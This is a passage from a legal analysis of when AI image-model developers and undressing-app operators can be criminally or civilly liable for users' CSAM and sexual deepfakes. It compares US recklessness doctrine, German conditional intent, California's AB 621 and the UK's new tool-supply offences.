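The Act requires belief that a crime will happen, which is a stricter standard than New York's belief that it is probable. Even so, the stricter standard may give little protection to a supplier with millions of users, which can be practically certain that one of them will make an abusive picture. An English court might hold that the Act requires belief about a more definite crime. If it did not, the supplier would depend on the defence of reasonableness, which its safeguards and the lawful uses of its model should strongly support. The same defence would be difficult for the undressing app's owner, who would have to explain why it was reasonable to offer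 a product whose main use he believed to be criminal. Parliament has since created offences that target such tools directly. In Germany, conditional intent can be enough for aiding.

US federal law has no general facilitation offence of this kind, but Congress sometimes writes a knowledge standard into a particular crime. Just Security gives the example of Roman Storm, whom prosecutors charged under a statute on unlicensed money transmission. The statute covers people who transmit funds they know to be criminal, whether or not they want to help the criminals.

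### Federal charging policy

The Justice Department has indicated that it will use its powers cautiously. In a speech to the digital asset industry on 21 August 2025, Matthew R. Galeotti, the acting head of its Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He added that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse. Someone who contributes code to an open-source project is not an accomplice without a specific intent to assist a crime.

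The speech was about cryptocurrency and mentioned AI only in passing, in an example of investment fraud, although Galeotti called the law "technology neutral". He also said the department would not approve new charges under one part of the money-transmission statute where software is truly decentralised and the third party has no custody or control over users' assets. By analogy, a developer that releases an image model's weights openly, and controls nothing after the download, has less reason to fear prosecution than a company that processes every request on its own servers.

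A speech about charging policy offers only limited reassurance, even to a developer who releases a model. It does not change the elements of any offence, and a later administration can abandon the policy. It also does not bind state prosecutors, who can bring their own cases. It is also unclear whether an app sold for digitally undressing people is a neutral tool.

### Investigations of X, xAI and OpenAI

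The most advanced criminal investigation of this kind is in Paris. Prosecutors were already examining alleged abuse of algorithms at the social network X when two French legislators complained on 2 January 2026 that Grok had generated and posted thousands of non-consensual sexual images there. According to a Hungarian report, itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, the prosecutors added the complaint to their case, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. French police and Europol searched X's Paris office on 3 February (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026).

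Elon Musk did not attend an interview with prosecutors scheduled for 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutors announced that investigating judges had taken over the case (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). They asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage that comes before any decision on a trial. The companies include xAI, renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence in 2026. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. Musk had earlier denied the original accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

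French law defines an accomplice as someone who *knowingly* facilitates an offence through aid or assistance. Going by that definition alone, prosecutors may not have to show that anyone at X or xAI wanted users to make or share abusive images. They would still have to establish what particular people knew and when.

Florida's investigation of OpenAI raises the same question about a user's violent crime. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has accused the company of facilitating the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that he widened an existing inquiry to consider criminal charges and filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026. In a separate civil case over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI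 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a criminal court accepted that OpenAI could not have known of the plan, a charge of aiding the shooting would fail for lack of knowledge, and the court would not need to consider intent.

In September 2026, while the inquiry was still under way, Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). The proposal would include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of the company (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). Uthmeier may simply want harsher penalties than Florida now has, but the request would also make sense if he doubts that ordinary accomplice law covers a chatbot company.

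## Recklessness and conditional intent

Where a statute requires only recklessness, it can be enough for a prosecutor to show that an AI company knew its users might commit crimes and carried on, even without proof that it wanted them to. The developer can separately contest each part of the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness: that it was aware of the risk, that the risk was substantial, that taking it was unjustified, and that doing so grossly departed from proper conduct.

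### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The best proof that a developer was aware of a risk is a test report or email that reached whoever approved the launch before they approved it. A developer whose tests found nothing has a good defence even if the tests were poor, because someone who honestly but foolishly believes that a filter works is not aware of the risk.

The size of the risk depends on how a court counts it. Suppose a filter lets through one abusive picture per ten million requests, and the app handles five million requests a day. The risk from any single request is tiny, but the company should expect an abusive picture every two days. The Code has no rule for choosing between the risk per request and the total risk. Since the company decided to offer the whole service, the total seems the fairer measure. But on that measure almost any popular image app carries a substantial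 risk, and the dispute becomes whether the risk was justified.

The lawful uses of photo editing justify some risk, but not a risk that the company could have removed without losing much, such as the risk created by letting the app undress people in uploaded photographs. Internal estimates of what the company would lose by adding a safeguard are therefore important evidence. They help the prosecution if the expected loss was small, and the defence if the safeguard would have blocked large numbers of medical images or swimwear advertisements.

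Whether the departure was gross depends largely on what other companies do. A developer that left out checks most of its competitors run will have difficulty arguing that its departure was not gross. One that did what everybody else did has a reasonable argument, though a weaker one if the whole industry was careless.

### Ford's acquittal and the decision not to charge Uber

In August 1978 a van struck a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway. The car caught fire and three teenagers died. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, alleging that its executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and disregarded the danger to save money. According to The Michigan Daily's *Ford found innocent in Pinto homicide case* (1980), the case was the first criminal prosecution of a corporation over a defective product. Ford faced a maximum fine of $10,000 on each of three counts. The jury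 acquitted the company on the fourth day of deliberations.

The judge had excluded Ford's own crash tests on earlier Pintos because the design had since changed. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) adds that the judge limited the question of recklessness to whether Ford had been too slow with its recall in the weeks before the crash. Jurors later said they thought Ford had been negligent, but not to the degree Indiana's homicide statute required. Because the question was limited to the recall, the acquittal is poor evidence of how a jury would judge a decision to launch a dangerous product. The ruling on the tests may matter more to AI developers, who replace their models often and could argue that test results for one version do not prove what they knew about the next.

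The law professor Richard Epstein thought that prosecutors should never have brought the case against Ford over the Pinto. In *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, he pointed out that civil law expects manufacturers to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the injuries it would prevent. A carmaker that does so will know that some people will die in its cars. If that knowledge made the company reckless, criminal law would punish it for a calculation that civil law demands. Epstein would have required proof that Ford's own staff believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. He thought it should have been decisive that the Pinto met federal standards and followed common industry practice, and that Ford's engineers used Pintos for their own families.

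An AI developer could borrow much of this argument. No filter is perfect, and a developer is not reckless merely because it launches a well-protected model knowing that a few abusive pictures will get through. But Epstein's test gives too much weight to the defendant's own opinion. On the usual reading of the Model Penal Code, the defendant must be aware of the risk, while the court decides whether it was justified. Otherwise a chief executive who sincerely believed that subscription income was worth some CSAM could not be reckless. Epstein's complaint about fair notice is harder to answer. The Indiana jury had to decide for itself how safe a car should be, and a jury in an AI case might have to decide for itself how effective an image filter should be.

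Lawyers also cite a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Fortune (2019) reports that the car's automatic braking was disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", and that Uber relied on the human operator to intervene. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but not the company. According to Just Security, the decision shows how hard it is to hold the makers of autonomous technology criminally liable unless they could clearly foresee the harm or disregarded known risks.

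Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the evidence, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so the letter supports only limited conclusions. She may have thought that nobody at the company was aware of a serious enough risk, or that a human operator was an adequate safeguard. The second explanation would help an AI company that relies on human moderators, but less so if its managers knew that the moderators could not keep up.

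### Repeated warnings

Warnings about a specific danger were central to *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California Supreme Court case. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two Presa Canario dogs, each weighing well over 100 pounds, in a San Francisco apartment. In January 2001, one of the dogs killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway.

The dogs' previous keeper had told Knoller that they had killed sheep. A vet had written to her that they would be "a liability in any household" and mentioned a recent attack by large dogs in which a boy lost an arm. While the couple kept the dogs in the apartment, the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. One had already bitten Whipple on the hand. The couple ignored a dog trainer's advice to have the dogs trained and use a choke collar. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle the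 larger dog, but she took him through the building without a muzzle.

A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, which in California can rest on "implied malice", a more serious relative of recklessness. The courts then disagreed about what she had to have known:

- The trial judge thought that she must have known there was a high probability of someone's death, and ordered a new trial because the evidence did not show this.
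- The appeal court thought it enough that she was aware of a risk of serious injury.
- The California Supreme Court rejected both tests. Knoller had to know that she was endangering someone's life and consciously disregard that danger, but she did not have to think death likely.

The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider. A court reinstated the murder conviction in 2008, and Knoller received 15 years to life, according to Fox News' *Appeals court upholds second-degree murder conviction in San Francisco dog mauling case*.

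Knoller was warned about these two dogs in particular, so she could not claim to know only what everyone knows about large dogs. The warnings continued for months, which gave her many chances to buy a muzzle. An AI company that has only read in the news that image models can produce CSAM has had a general warning. If it has received 30 complaints about pictures of children from its own app and left the feature unchanged, a jury could conclude that it chose to accept the risk.

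*Knoller* also requires that the defendant knew of a risk of the same harm that is charged. The trial judge was sure the couple knew that the dogs would badly hurt somebody, but that was not enough for murder. By the same reasoning, complaints about nude pictures of adults would not automatically prove that a company was aware of a risk of CSAM. But if an app will undress anyone in a photograph, knowing that it makes nude pictures of adults comes close to knowing that it could make CSAM.

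The comparison with Knoller is limited because she was holding the leash, whereas an AI company can blame the user who chose to commit a crime. Ford similarly blamed the driver of the van.

### The German study

German law has no category called recklessness. A supplier who foresees that users may make CSAM and accepts that possibility has conditional intent, while one who seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. Only the first can be liable under the CSAM provisions, because the German Criminal Code punishes negligence only where a provision expressly says so, and those provisions do not.

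In January 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined how prosecutors might prove conditional intent. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed the same hypothetical case. Computer scientists compared their answers, and the groups then met to settle disagreements. In the base scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and makes realistic CSAM with it. The person responsible for the model had taken state-of-the-art precautions during training, and the terms of use did not mention CSAM. That person could be guilty of aiding the user's crime, but only if prosecutors proved intent. The researchers then varied the model's properties to see what would make intent easier or harder to prove.

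| Property | Effect on the case against the supplier |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | It makes no difference whether the model is for furniture catalogues or for advertisements with people in them |
| Nudity | Naming nudity as an intended use helps to prove intent; if the stated purpose includes CSAM, intent is clear |
| Terms of use | A ban on CSAM gives no protection, and may be evidence that the supplier foresaw and accepted the risk |
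| Moderation | State-of-the-art safeguards make a charge of aiding unlikely if they reduce the risk to a tolerable level; missing or outdated ones may show acceptance |
| Storage | Storing users' CSAM creates no liability until the supplier learns of it, after which it must act without delay |
| Sharing | Knowingly letting users share CSAM through the service may amount to aiding its distribution |

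Moderation matters most because prosecutors can rarely observe directly whether a supplier accepted a risk, and have to infer it from what the supplier did about that risk. The researchers warn that rejecting a safeguard because of its cost could itself become evidence against the supplier, which is nearly the opposite of Epstein's position on the Pinto. Steffen Herbold, one of the researchers, applied the test to Grok in a university statement by Haimerl (2026). He doubted that restricting image generation to paying customers was enough, since users could so easily get around Grok's safeguards.

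Technical expertise also worsens a supplier's legal position. The researchers argue that experienced developers do not fully trust that nobody will misuse a model, though an amateur might. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks. A proper assessment should identify CSAM as a risk, and the provider could then hardly deny having foreseen it.

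The study may stretch conditional intent too far. If a court can infer acceptance of misuse from poor safeguards, a careless supplier could be convicted of a crime that the legislature limited to intentional acts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also restricted liability for ordinary professional services. A provider who merely thinks a customer might use a service for crime is usually not an aider, unless the customer was recognisably inclined to commit one. Under that rule, the supplier of a general image model with millions of unknown users seems not to be liable as an aider, but the supplier of an undressing app may be.

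Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that other experts might read the law differently, and they knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. But they cite the unexpected prosecution of the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary. A Munich court gave him a suspended two-year sentence in 1998 because the internet provider's customers had accessed CSAM, though a higher court overturned the conviction. Moving abroad would not remove the risk, because German authorities can prosecute CSAM offences even if they were committed elsewhere and involved no Germans.

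### Whether a ban on CSAM can help to prove guilt

The study's oddest finding concerns terms of use. A company that forbids users to make CSAM has clearly considered that they might, so the ban is fair evidence of foresight. But conditional intent also requires acceptance, and a ban suggests that the company does not accept that outcome. The ban also adds little to the evidence of foresight, which is rarely in doubt for a supplier of image models. If courts took the finding literally, a company would be legally safer leaving the ban out of its terms.

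The finding makes more sense when the company did nothing beyond the ban. If it does not enforce its terms and the app has no filter, this suggests that the company recognised the problem but settled for a written rule. The missing safeguards are then the evidence that it accepted the abuse, and the ban shows only that it had thought of it. If the company closes the accounts of users who break the rule, the ban is evidence that it did not accept the abuse.

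California's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (AB 621, 2025) takes a more modest approach. A service that exists mainly to make sexual deepfakes cannot defend itself by pointing to a statement that users must have the consent of the person shown, but the statute does not treat that statement as evidence of guilt.

### When the two standards give different answers

Suppose tests at the small image company show that its filter misses some sexual pictures of children. An engineer installs a new filter, and the chief executive launches the app the same day without repeating the tests. She writes to a colleague, "It might still let a few through, but I honestly think we'll be fine."

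Under an American statute that required recklessness, she would be at serious risk of conviction. She knew that a risk remained, and another day of testing would have cost the company very little. Her optimism does not help her much, because recklessness does not require her to have accepted the result. A German court could acquit her if it believed that she seriously trusted the new filter, but it might not believe this, since she had just read a report of the old filter failing.

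Suppose she had written, "Some customers will use it for this, and we can live with that," and had installed no filter. That would be good evidence of conditional intent, and a German prosecutor could charge her with aiding her customers' crimes. An American prosecutor could show that she was reckless, but accomplice liability under federal law requires purpose, so the prosecutor would need a different offence for which recklessness is enough.

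### Punitive damages

In American civil courts, consciously disregarding a danger can lead to punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. Ford had to pay them in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (California Court of Appeal, 1981), after a 1972 Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, was severely burned. The jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) notes that Ford ended up owing $3.5 million of the punitive award.

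California allows punitive damages for "oppression, fraud or malice". In a 1979 case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court held that consciously disregarding the probable dangerous consequences of one's conduct could be enough for malice, even without a wish to hurt anyone. The claimant now needs clear and convincing evidence, according to Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages*, which is more than civil claims usually require but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. To recover punitive damages from a company, the claimant must also connect the malice to an officer, director or managing agent. If the content moderator was the only person at the image company who had read the complaints, the girl could probably not recover punitive damages from the company.

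### Liability for speech

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) made recklessness the constitutional minimum for convicting someone over threatening speech. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him of stalking her. Its courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The US Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least that Counterman consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would understand his messages as threats of violence. The Court feared that people would otherwise hold back lawful speech in case someone misread it, much as it had feared in 1959 that booksellers would stop stocking lawful books.

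*Counterman* was a criminal case, but the Court relied partly on defamation law, under which a public figure who sues must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An AI company facing a civil suit over sexual images of adults could use this to argue that the images are speech and that the Constitution therefore protects it from liability for mere negligence. Both steps are uncertain, because courts have not settled whether a model's output is the company's speech, and *Counterman* concerned threats, not intimate images. The argument is weaker still for CSAM that shows an identifiable child.

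### California's AB 621

AB 621, which California's governor approved in October 2025, allows a person shown in a sexual deepfake to sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" either of two wrongs. The statute does not define recklessness. The first wrong is creating and intentionally disclosing such material, and the second is intentionally disclosing material that someone else created. In both cases, the person who disclosed the material must have known, or had reason to know, that the person shown did not consent or was a minor.

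To "disclose" material means to publish it or make it available to the public. If the neighbour makes the picture of the girl and keeps it to himself, he has committed neither wrong, and the company behind a general image app has not aided one. The company is exposed to liability once he posts the picture online.

The statute is much stricter with a "deepfake pornography service", meaning one whose "primary purpose" is to create such material. It treats the owner or operator as having created and disclosed the pictures, and presumes they knew there was no consent unless they can produce the depicted person's express written consent. A claimant who sues an undressing app therefore does not have to prove recklessness. But a general chatbot is probably not such a service, even if it makes thousands of sexual deepfakes, because making them is not its main purpose.

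Recklessness matters more for the companies that keep undressing apps running. An analysis for the California Legislature lists hosting providers, payment processors and content promoters as targets of the law. A developer that lets an undressing app use its image model over the internet could plausibly be another. The law presumes a violation if such a company is still serving the app 30 days after a victim or public prosecutor sends it sufficient evidence. Until the company receives that evidence, the claimant has to prove that it knew about the abuse or was reckless.

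A successful claimant can choose between compensation for actual harm and a fixed sum of $1,500 to $50,000, and can also seek punitive damages. The upper limit rises to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Malice requires more than recklessness. The defendant must either have intended to cause harm or have engaged in "despicable" conduct while aware of the probable harmful consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them.

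The statute does not apply to conduct that federal law protects, including under Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. A company that hosts an undressing app's website is likely to rely on Section 230. The app's operator has a weaker claim to that protection because its model makes the pictures.

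## Offences of making or supplying tools for abusive images

California's AB 621 makes the operator of an undressing app liable once someone has published a picture. The UK Parliament has gone further and made it a crime to make or supply such an app. A prosecutor does not have to identify a user, find an abusive picture or show that the company wanted anyone to make one, so the app company in the example could be guilty even if the neighbour had never used the app.

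The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds two such offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 72 creates section 46A, on tools for making CSAM, and section 99 creates section 66I, on tools for making fake intimate images of adults. Two ministers described the second offence as a ban on "nudification tools" in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). They wrote that it was aimed at the people and companies who design, supply and profit from the tools, not at individual users.

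Sentencing gives another reason for a separate offence. Bailie (2026) reports in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that in England and Wales only magistrates can try someone for making a fake intimate image of an adult. A supplier convicted as an accomplice to that crime would face the same low maximum sentence as the maker. Under section 66I, the supplier can go to prison for up to three years, so the law now treats supplying the tool as more serious than using it once. That is defensible because one app can be used to make fake nude images of thousands of women.

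The drawback of this approach is that the law has to define the forbidden tool. Parliament did not mean to ban image editors, but a skilled user can make a fake nude with almost any of them.

| | Section 46A | Section 66I |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Sexual abuse images of children | Fake intimate images of adults |
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply the tool | The same, except possessing |
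| What the prosecution must prove about the tool | Someone made or adapted it for creating such images, or for helping to create them | A reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for that use |
| Main defence, which the defendant must prove | The defendant did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was (not available to makers or adapters) | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
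| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

Both offences apply to a "thing", which includes a program, electronic information and a service. The government added "service" to section 46A in March 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, welcomed the change because much of modern AI runs in the cloud and never reaches the user's hard drive (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026). A company that only sells access to a model therefore still supplies a "thing".

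### Section 46A and the purpose of the tool

A person commits the section 46A offence by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. The clearest case is an offender who sells a model trained on abuse imagery. The images include photographs, realistic fakes and "prohibited images", which in English law include drawings and cartoons, so the offence also covers someone who builds a tool for making sexual cartoons of children.

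Section 46A does not specify whose view of the tool's purpose counts when the defendant is its maker. Section 66I has an express reasonable-person test, and the lack of one in section 46A suggests that a court should look at what the maker actually intended. English courts also presume that a serious crime requires proof of a guilty mind unless Parliament indicates otherwise. On that reading, making or adapting a tool is close to a purpose offence. This would also explain why makers cannot use the defence of ignorance, because someone who builds a tool for creating abuse images can hardly be unaware of what it is.

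Suppliers are in a different position. Suppose the small image company had found its model on a file-sharing site, where a stranger had already trained it on abuse imagery, and put it into the app without checking its origins. The prosecution would have to prove what the stranger made the model for and that the company supplied it. The company would then have to prove that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect the model's purpose. A suggestive file name or a few sample pictures on the download page could defeat this defence. Someone who merely possesses the tool also has a defence if it arrived unrequested and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

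In the original version of the example, the company retrained a general model to make people look more lifelike. Section 46A probably does not cover this, even if the company later discovers that customers are making CSAM, because the discovery does not change what it made the model for. The section could apply if the company then loosened its filters to keep those customers, since it would be adapting the service with their use in mind.

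The offence cannot yet be tested in court. In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Under section 255, most of the Act's provisions start only on a date the Secretary of State sets by regulations. Prosecutors cannot charge anyone under section 46A for conduct before that date.

### Section 66I and the reasonable person

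Section 66I is in force, and it requires no proof of what the defendant wanted, knew or foresaw. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), which assesses the offence against the European Convention on Human Rights, calls it a strict liability offence. The prosecution must prove that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered to supply the thing. It must also prove that a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant did so for it to be used as a generator of purported intimate images.

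For the second requirement, the jury judges how the product appears instead of what the defendant thought. If an app owner advertises his product as an undressing app and its only button removes clothes, the jury can disregard even a sincere belief that it is a fashion tool.

"Strict liability" is also a slightly misleading name, because a defendant who proves that it took *all* reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use is not guilty. In substance the offence is closer to negligence with the burden of proof reversed. It may be a demanding form of negligence, since leaving out a single cheap and obvious safeguard could defeat the defence.

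Hanson and Levitt wrote that the offence covers all intimate image generators, whether or not people use them for consensual images. A company that sells an adult performer a tool for making nude pictures of herself has, on the face of it, committed the offence. It can avoid liability only through the defence, which does take consent into account. The company might establish the defence by checking that each customer is the person in the uploaded photograph.

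Section 66I uses the definition of the images from an earlier offence. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, a purported intimate image must appear to be a photograph or film of a person, appear to be of an adult and appear to show the person in an intimate state. A tool that produces only images of invented people is probably outside the offence, because the images don't show a real person. A tool that works only on pictures of children is also outside it, which leaves a gap until section 46A comes into force. The gap is narrow in practice, because an app that undresses whoever appears in a photograph is a generator by virtue of what it does to adults, and the offence still covers the company that supplies it even though the app also works on children.

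### Who has to prove what

In an English criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to disprove a defence once the defendant has raised some evidence for it. Both new offences reverse this by requiring the defendant "to prove" the defence, which conventionally means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. If a jury is sure that an app is a generator but cannot decide whether its supplier took all reasonable steps, it must therefore convict under section 66I, although it would acquit under the normal rule.

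Article 6 of the Convention protects the presumption of innocence, so the government had to justify reversing the burden of proof. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice argue that the prosecution keeps the overall burden, because it must first prove the act and the apparent purpose beyond reasonable doubt. They add that a supplier knows what precautions it took and can demonstrate them, whereas many cases would be impossible to bring if the prosecution had to prove their absence. To defend strict liability, they rely on *R v G*, a 2008 House of Lords decision which held that the Convention does not control how much fault a legislature requires for a crime.

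The argument from knowledge is strong when applied to a company that runs its own service, because the company has the filter settings, test results and records of closed accounts, while the police start with none of these. The argument is weaker on what was reasonable. A small company can prove what it did, but it may not know which safeguards larger companies use or how well they work, and a prosecutor with an expert witness could always suggest another safeguard. Courts will probably have to interpret "all reasonable steps" in light of a company's size and resources if the defence is to help anyone but the largest suppliers.

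A company that wants to rely on the defence will need to have tested its safeguards. Making a fake nude of an adult is a crime only without that person's consent, so the company can test its filters using photographs of staff who have freely agreed, even without the planned defence for authorised testers. Fear of prosecution is therefore a weaker excuse for not testing these filters than for not testing safeguards against CSAM.

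On 15 October 2026 the Home Office published guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can influence which suppliers the police investigate but does not settle what section 66I means. No prosecution under the section appears to have been reported, and the courts have yet to interpret it.

### A general image model with weak filters

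Suppose a company offers a general image model that can retouch photographs or turn sketches into posters. Users can get past its nudity filter by asking for "sheer" clothing, and several thousand do so with photographs of women they know. Whether the company has committed the section 66I offence depends mostly on the words "for use as".

A prosecutor would first point out that the section does not require the tool to be "solely", "mainly" or "specifically" for intimate images, and a thing can be for more than one use. The reasonable person must consider all the circumstances, which can include customers' known uses of the tool, complaints to the company and its decision to leave the loophole open. Because the company supplies the service anew each day, it cannot rely on how innocent the product looked at launch. The prosecutor could also cite the defence of taking all reasonable steps to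 prevent misuse. The supplier of a dedicated undressing app will rarely be able to show that it took such steps, so the defence seems to assume that the offence can reach suppliers with a respectable product.

The company would answer that "for use as" describes a purpose, not a capability. People use kitchen knives in assaults, but no reasonable person would say that a shop supplies them for use as weapons. If capability were enough, every photo editor would be a generator and its supplier would have to prove its innocence. A weak filter shows that the company did not prevent a use, not that it supplied the model for that use. The defence would still serve a purpose if the offence did not cover general models, because adult services that check consent would need it.

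Ministers' statements favour the company, but English courts consult such statements only when a statute is ambiguous and the statement is clear. In January 2026, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the planned offence would not include general-purpose tools "not designed solely or principally" to generate non-consensual images, as Hansard's *Social Media* (2026) records. She was speaking almost six weeks before the government tabled the clause, which does not contain the limit she described. A judge who found the clause's wording plain would not consider her statement.

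If the only evidence against the company is a weak filter, the company has the better argument. The model would naturally be described as a tool for making pictures, and courts are reluctant to stretch a criminal statute to cover a product that millions of people use in ordinary ways. The company's position worsens with each fact that suggests it offers undressing as a feature, such as a menu option for removing clothes, advertisements showing before-and-after pictures of women, or an email proposing to relax the filter because users who want nudes pay well. At some point, a reasonable person would say that the company supplies the model for making nudes as well as posters.

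The weak filter would matter far more once the prosecution had proved that the model was a generator. The company would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, and a known loophole that a competitor closed in a week would probably defeat that defence. Filters are only modest evidence of what a model is for, but the outcome of the case may depend on them at this second stage. A cautious company would fix the loophole without waiting for a court to decide whether its model is a generator.

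### The duty that Parliament rejected

Some peers thought that offences aimed at specialised tools missed most of the problem. On 2 March 2026 Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed requiring every provider of an online service to assess the risk of people using it to create child sexual abuse images. According to Hansard, a provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on measures to reduce it. Reports would have gone to Ofcom, the communications regulator, or to the National Crime Agency if the Online Safety Act did not cover the service. A provider outside the Act would have committed an offence if it failed to agree to measures or carry them out, with a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

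Kidron said that the government had narrowed an earlier amendment of hers to files created "deliberately and exclusively" to produce child abuse images. Section 46A does not contain the word "exclusively", and a model built for two purposes, one of them producing such images, would seem to satisfy the text. But her wider point was correct, since the section does not cover a general model that nobody made for abuse, however often people misuse it.

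Lord Hanson replied for the government that the new duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act and could create legal uncertainty. He preferred to extend that Act to chatbots through regulations. Kidron answered that officials had told her the extension would not cover other generative models. Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, supported the aim but asked what standard the companies' assessments would have to meet and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121.

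*UK plan to criminalize platform bosses over abusive images backed by lawmakers* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in April lawmakers also dropped proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful AI chatbots. Instead, they accepted a government commitment to report on steps towards regulating chatbots. This history makes it harder to argue that the 2026 Act already punishes the supplier of a general model for inadequate safeguards. A prosecutor could reply that the rejected duty concerned images of children and would have applied to a provider with no connection to undressing tools, so its defeat shows little about section 66I.

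### Hosts, directors and companies abroad

Both offences have the same exemptions for internet services. A network operator that carries a tool from one person to another commits no offence if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content. Temporary copies made to speed up delivery are also exempt, subject to conditions. A site that stores a file for a user has the protection described earlier, which depends on what the site knew. That protection does not apply if the user was acting under the site's authority or control, so a company cannot have a contractor upload the tool and then claim to be only a host.

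A knowledge standard therefore applies to hosts, and something close to negligence to suppliers. Disputes are likely over businesses that do some of both. An app store stores other people's software, and may also review each app, recommend some and take a share of the price. The exemption covers "storing", but a prosecutor could argue that recommending and selling an undressing app is offering to supply it. The store would then fall under section 66I, with only the reasonable-steps defence to rely on. The app's operator cannot claim the exemption, because the model on its servers is its own and not a file from a user.

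When a company commits either offence, a director, manager or similar officer who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. Connivance roughly means knowing what is going on and letting it continue. A chief executive who approves an undressing feature has consented, but a finance director who never learned of the feature has not, even if a more attentive colleague would have asked about it. Parliament could also have covered directors whose neglect led to the company's offence, as British health and safety law does. Unusually, prosecutors can convict the company without proving any state of mind but must show awareness to convict the people who run it. An individual sentenced to at least 12 months for either offence comes under the notification rules for sex offenders.

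Both sections apply to bodies formed under UK law even when they act abroad, so a British company cannot avoid them by moving its engineers overseas. The sections do not extend in the same way to foreign companies. An American developer's liability would depend on whether a court regards offering a service to people in England as supplying it there. That seems a reasonable reading of "supply", but collecting evidence and bringing the company's officers to trial would be much harder.

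### Texas, Minnesota and the European Union

Texas set a far higher standard of fault. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes, or of helping to produce them. This is narrower than purpose in the Model Penal Code, which allows a person to have other aims as well. If a court believed that the owner of an undressing app also meant to serve consenting adults, his intent would not be "sole". A company is also not liable under the Act merely because somebody else used its system in a prohibited way. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, through civil penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot put right. The Act seems to cover few, if any, suppliers that other laws do not, apart from an offender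 who sells a model trained for abuse.

Minnesota, which legislated on nudification technology in 2026, began by focusing on what the tool does. A bill introduced there in 2025 would have prohibited anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting people use it to nudify an image of an identifiable person. It proposed a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Under that wording, neither the supplier's intent nor the product's main purpose would matter, so a general model with a weak filter would be as exposed to liability as a dedicated app. A company challenging such a rule in an American court could invoke Section 230, and could also argue that a ban covering consensual and satirical images restricts more speech than the First Amendment allows.

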